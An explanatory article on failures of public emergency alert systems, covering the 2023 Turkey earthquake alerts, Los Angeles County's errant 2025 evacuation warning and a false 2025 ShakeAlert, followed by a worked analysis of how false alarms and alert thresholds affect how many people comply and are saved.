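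At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. Seven seconds after it began, Google's Android earthquake alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5, and the estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. About half a million phones received a quiet notification. Only 469 received the alarm that could have woken their owners, although 10 million people could have received it up to 35 seconds before the shaking, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later the same day.

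Better phone warnings were possible that morning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that a different smartphone network gave its users up to 58 seconds' warning before life-threatening shaking.

After changing its algorithm, Google simulated the first earthquake again, and the system produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts. The company had told the BBC in 2023 that the system performed well, and more than two years passed before its researchers published what had gone wrong. Most people who should have been woken by an alert had no way of knowing that they had missed one, so they may have kept trusting the system more than its performance justified.

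People have responded to the system since. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that it warned more than 16 million users of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, people posted videos of phones blaring and residents rushing outside before the worst shaking (Harvard EPS, *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, 2026). These videos show that some people act on the alerts, but not what share do, because people who ignored an alert had little reason to film.

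### An evacuation warning for ten million people

In January 2025, Los Angeles County issued both late and false emergency warnings within days of each other. Local members of Congress opened an inquiry after people blamed the late warnings for deaths in the Eaton fire and the false ones alarmed millions who were in no danger, according to Government Technology's *Congress Members Probing L.A. County’s Faulty Emergency Alert System*.

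At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, county staff sent an evacuation warning for neighbourhoods near the new Kenneth fire. They had selected the right area, but the warning went to the whole county. Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) put the number of recipients at nearly 10 million, plus some in neighbouring counties. The wording was too vague for recipients to tell that the warning was meant for other people.

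The map outline of the warned area had not reached the federal alert channel, and Genasys's software did not tell staff that it was missing, according to the report summarised in *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). Genasys blames a network disruption but could not reproduce the fault. Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

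False alerts continued for days as phones received old messages, including one that LAist says arrived at 4:24 a.m. with no correction afterward. The county first suspected that cell towers coming back online were the cause, but the congressional report attributed the alerts to technical problems such as network overload and long alert durations. Long Beach officials set up their own online dashboard and urged residents not to disregard further notices, according to the Long Beach Post.

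Los Angeles County had the state send its alerts from 10 to 30 January. In a letter to Congress, the county said that its software now warns staff if an alert is about to go to the whole county, and that messages now carry a date and time (Los Angeles County, 2025). The county didn't report in the letter whether fewer people obeyed later evacuation orders. Its independent review of the January fires left out the errant alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

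### An earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early-warning system for the West Coast, uses seismometers instead of phones to detect earthquakes. On the morning of 4 December 2025, it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts with instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy, according to Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. The agency quickly cancelled the alert. Its operations lead told KQED that the system had previously alerted too many people to real earthquakes, but that this was its first completely false alert.

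USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five stations. Faulty communications corrupted the readings from three, the fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a town. The safeguards that should have rejected such signals were insufficient, and the agency is changing how the software recognises these signals. Requiring several stations to agree gives much less protection when one communications fault can affect three of them.

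The published explanations do not attribute any of these three failures to machine learning. An ordinary software fault caused the Los Angeles alert, and broken equipment combined with inadequate filters caused the Nevada one. In Turkey the algorithm miscalculated the earthquake's size, but Physics World describes a method that searches for an earthquake whose waves would fit the phones' readings, not a model trained on examples. The cases are still relevant to AI tools because a person whose phone sounds an alarm can't tell what kind of software set it off.

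### Choosing a threshold when compliance can fall

Lowering a warning system's alert threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. If each false alarm makes people slightly less likely to act next time, a more sensitive system can save fewer people.

Suppose a region has 10 dangerous storms in a decade, each endangering 1,000 people, and everyone who acts on a warning escapes harm. Assume also that 80% of people act at first and that each false alarm lowers that share by half a percentage point. If storms and false alarms are spread evenly over the decade, average compliance is 80% minus half the total drop.

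| Threshold | Storms caught | False alarms | Average compliance | People saved | People saved if compliance stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 5 | 78.75% | 4,725 | 4,800 |
| Middle | 8 | 20 | 75% | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| Low | 9 | 60 | 65% | 5,850 | 7,200 |

The low threshold catches the most storms but saves 150 fewer people than the middle one. It would be the best choice if each false alarm reduced compliance by less than about 0.42 percentage points.

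The lost compliance also gives a value for c, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Halfway through the decade at the middle threshold, 75% of people act on a warning and the system has four storms still to catch. One extra false alarm means that about five fewer people act in each of those storms, or 20 in total. Catching one more storm saves 750 people, so c is 750/20, or 37.5, and a warning is worth sending if the chance of a dangerous storm is above 1/(1 + c), or 2.6%. Moving to the low threshold adds 40 false alarms and one caught storm, so one in 41 of the extra warnings is right (2.4%), slightly below the 2.6% needed. This calculation leaves out what people lose by sheltering or evacuating unnecessarily, which would lower c.

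Estimates from the field studies can replace the assumed half-point. The false-alarm ratio is 71% at the middle threshold and 87% at the low one. With 75% compliance, the middle threshold saves 6,000 people. Trainor and colleagues' result for any protective action implies about 69% compliance at the low threshold, which would save about 6,190. Their steeper result for sheltering implies about 58% compliance if everyone either shelters or does nothing, which would save only 5,250. If Lim and colleagues are right that the ratio makes no difference to compliance, the low threshold saves 6,750. The best threshold therefore depends on which study is right and, if it is Trainor and colleagues', on which of their results is used.

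Ripberger and colleagues' results suggest that misses can lower compliance too. In the example, the middle threshold misses two storms and the low threshold misses one. If each miss lowered compliance by more than about 4.3 percentage points, the low threshold would again save more people.

US tornado forecasters have moved towards a higher threshold for warnings, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons sees merit in this because of the casualty results, but Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. Their argument is better for a single storm, because the loss of future compliance from one more false alarm is small and uncertain, while people in the storm's path may die. Mackie (2016), in *‘Deaf Ears'*, notes that agencies may delay a warning or play down a threat because they fear tiring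 the public, which risks harm now to avoid possible harm later. The argument for a higher threshold is stronger against a general policy that would add dozens of false alarms.

Earthquake warnings can probably use a lower threshold than evacuation orders, because getting under a table takes seconds. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, reports that 79% of people who got an alert but felt no shaking still rated it very helpful. The survey was voluntary and could not include anyone who had switched the alerts off in annoyance. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, show that shaking varies so much from place to place that, even with an earthquake's exact size and location, a system will miss many people who experience damaging shaking. A lower threshold reduces these misses but causes more false alerts.

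### What keeps people responding

Agencies generally agree that they should correct a false alert quickly. In January 2020 the Canadian province of Ontario sent out a false alert about a nuclear power plant and took 108 minutes to send a correction. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro cite a study that identified this delay as a significant problem, because it left millions of people wondering about a nuclear accident. A fast correction spares people fear and needless journeys. It is reasonable to guess that it also makes them more likely to comply with the next real alert, but none of the work described here tests this by comparing fast and slow corrections.

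No study has directly tested whether explaining a near miss to the public keeps people responsive. A third of Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought of false alarms as warnings without good cause, so telling people that a funnel cloud formed but never touched down might help. However, people's definition of a false alarm did not predict whether they took action. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that people would at least be receptive to an explanation. Their respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

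There is better evidence for giving a probability. In the road-salting experiment, people who also saw the chance of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. One likely reason is that a mild night doesn't make a forecast of "30% chance of frost" look wrong. A public warning would need to state what the probability refers to. In the earlier example, "one chance in four of a tornado in this area" is true, but a household's risk is 1 in 400. A family that mistakes the first figure for its own risk may feel deceived after five quiet nights. The message must also be short, because US phone alerts hold at most 360 characters, and only 90 on some phones.

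More precise targeting prevents some false alarms without missing more emergencies. If an alert reaches only the people in danger, nobody else has a reason to discount the next one. The US communications regulator gave mobile providers until December 2026 to add maps that show recipients where they are relative to the emergency. A map like this could have shown most of the 10 million people in Los Angeles that the fire was far away, but it would have needed the outline of the warned area, which didn't reach their phones. A place name in the text is therefore a useful backup.

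Preparation may matter more than any of these measures. Among Trainor and colleagues' respondents, households with an emergency plan had about twice the odds of taking action as those without one. Their model predicts about the same increase from lowering the false-alarm ratio by 38 percentage points. Cautious people are more likely both to make a plan and to shelter, so persuading others to make one would probably have a smaller effect. Even so, a plan can help because the family doesn't have to decide where to go after the alarm sounds.
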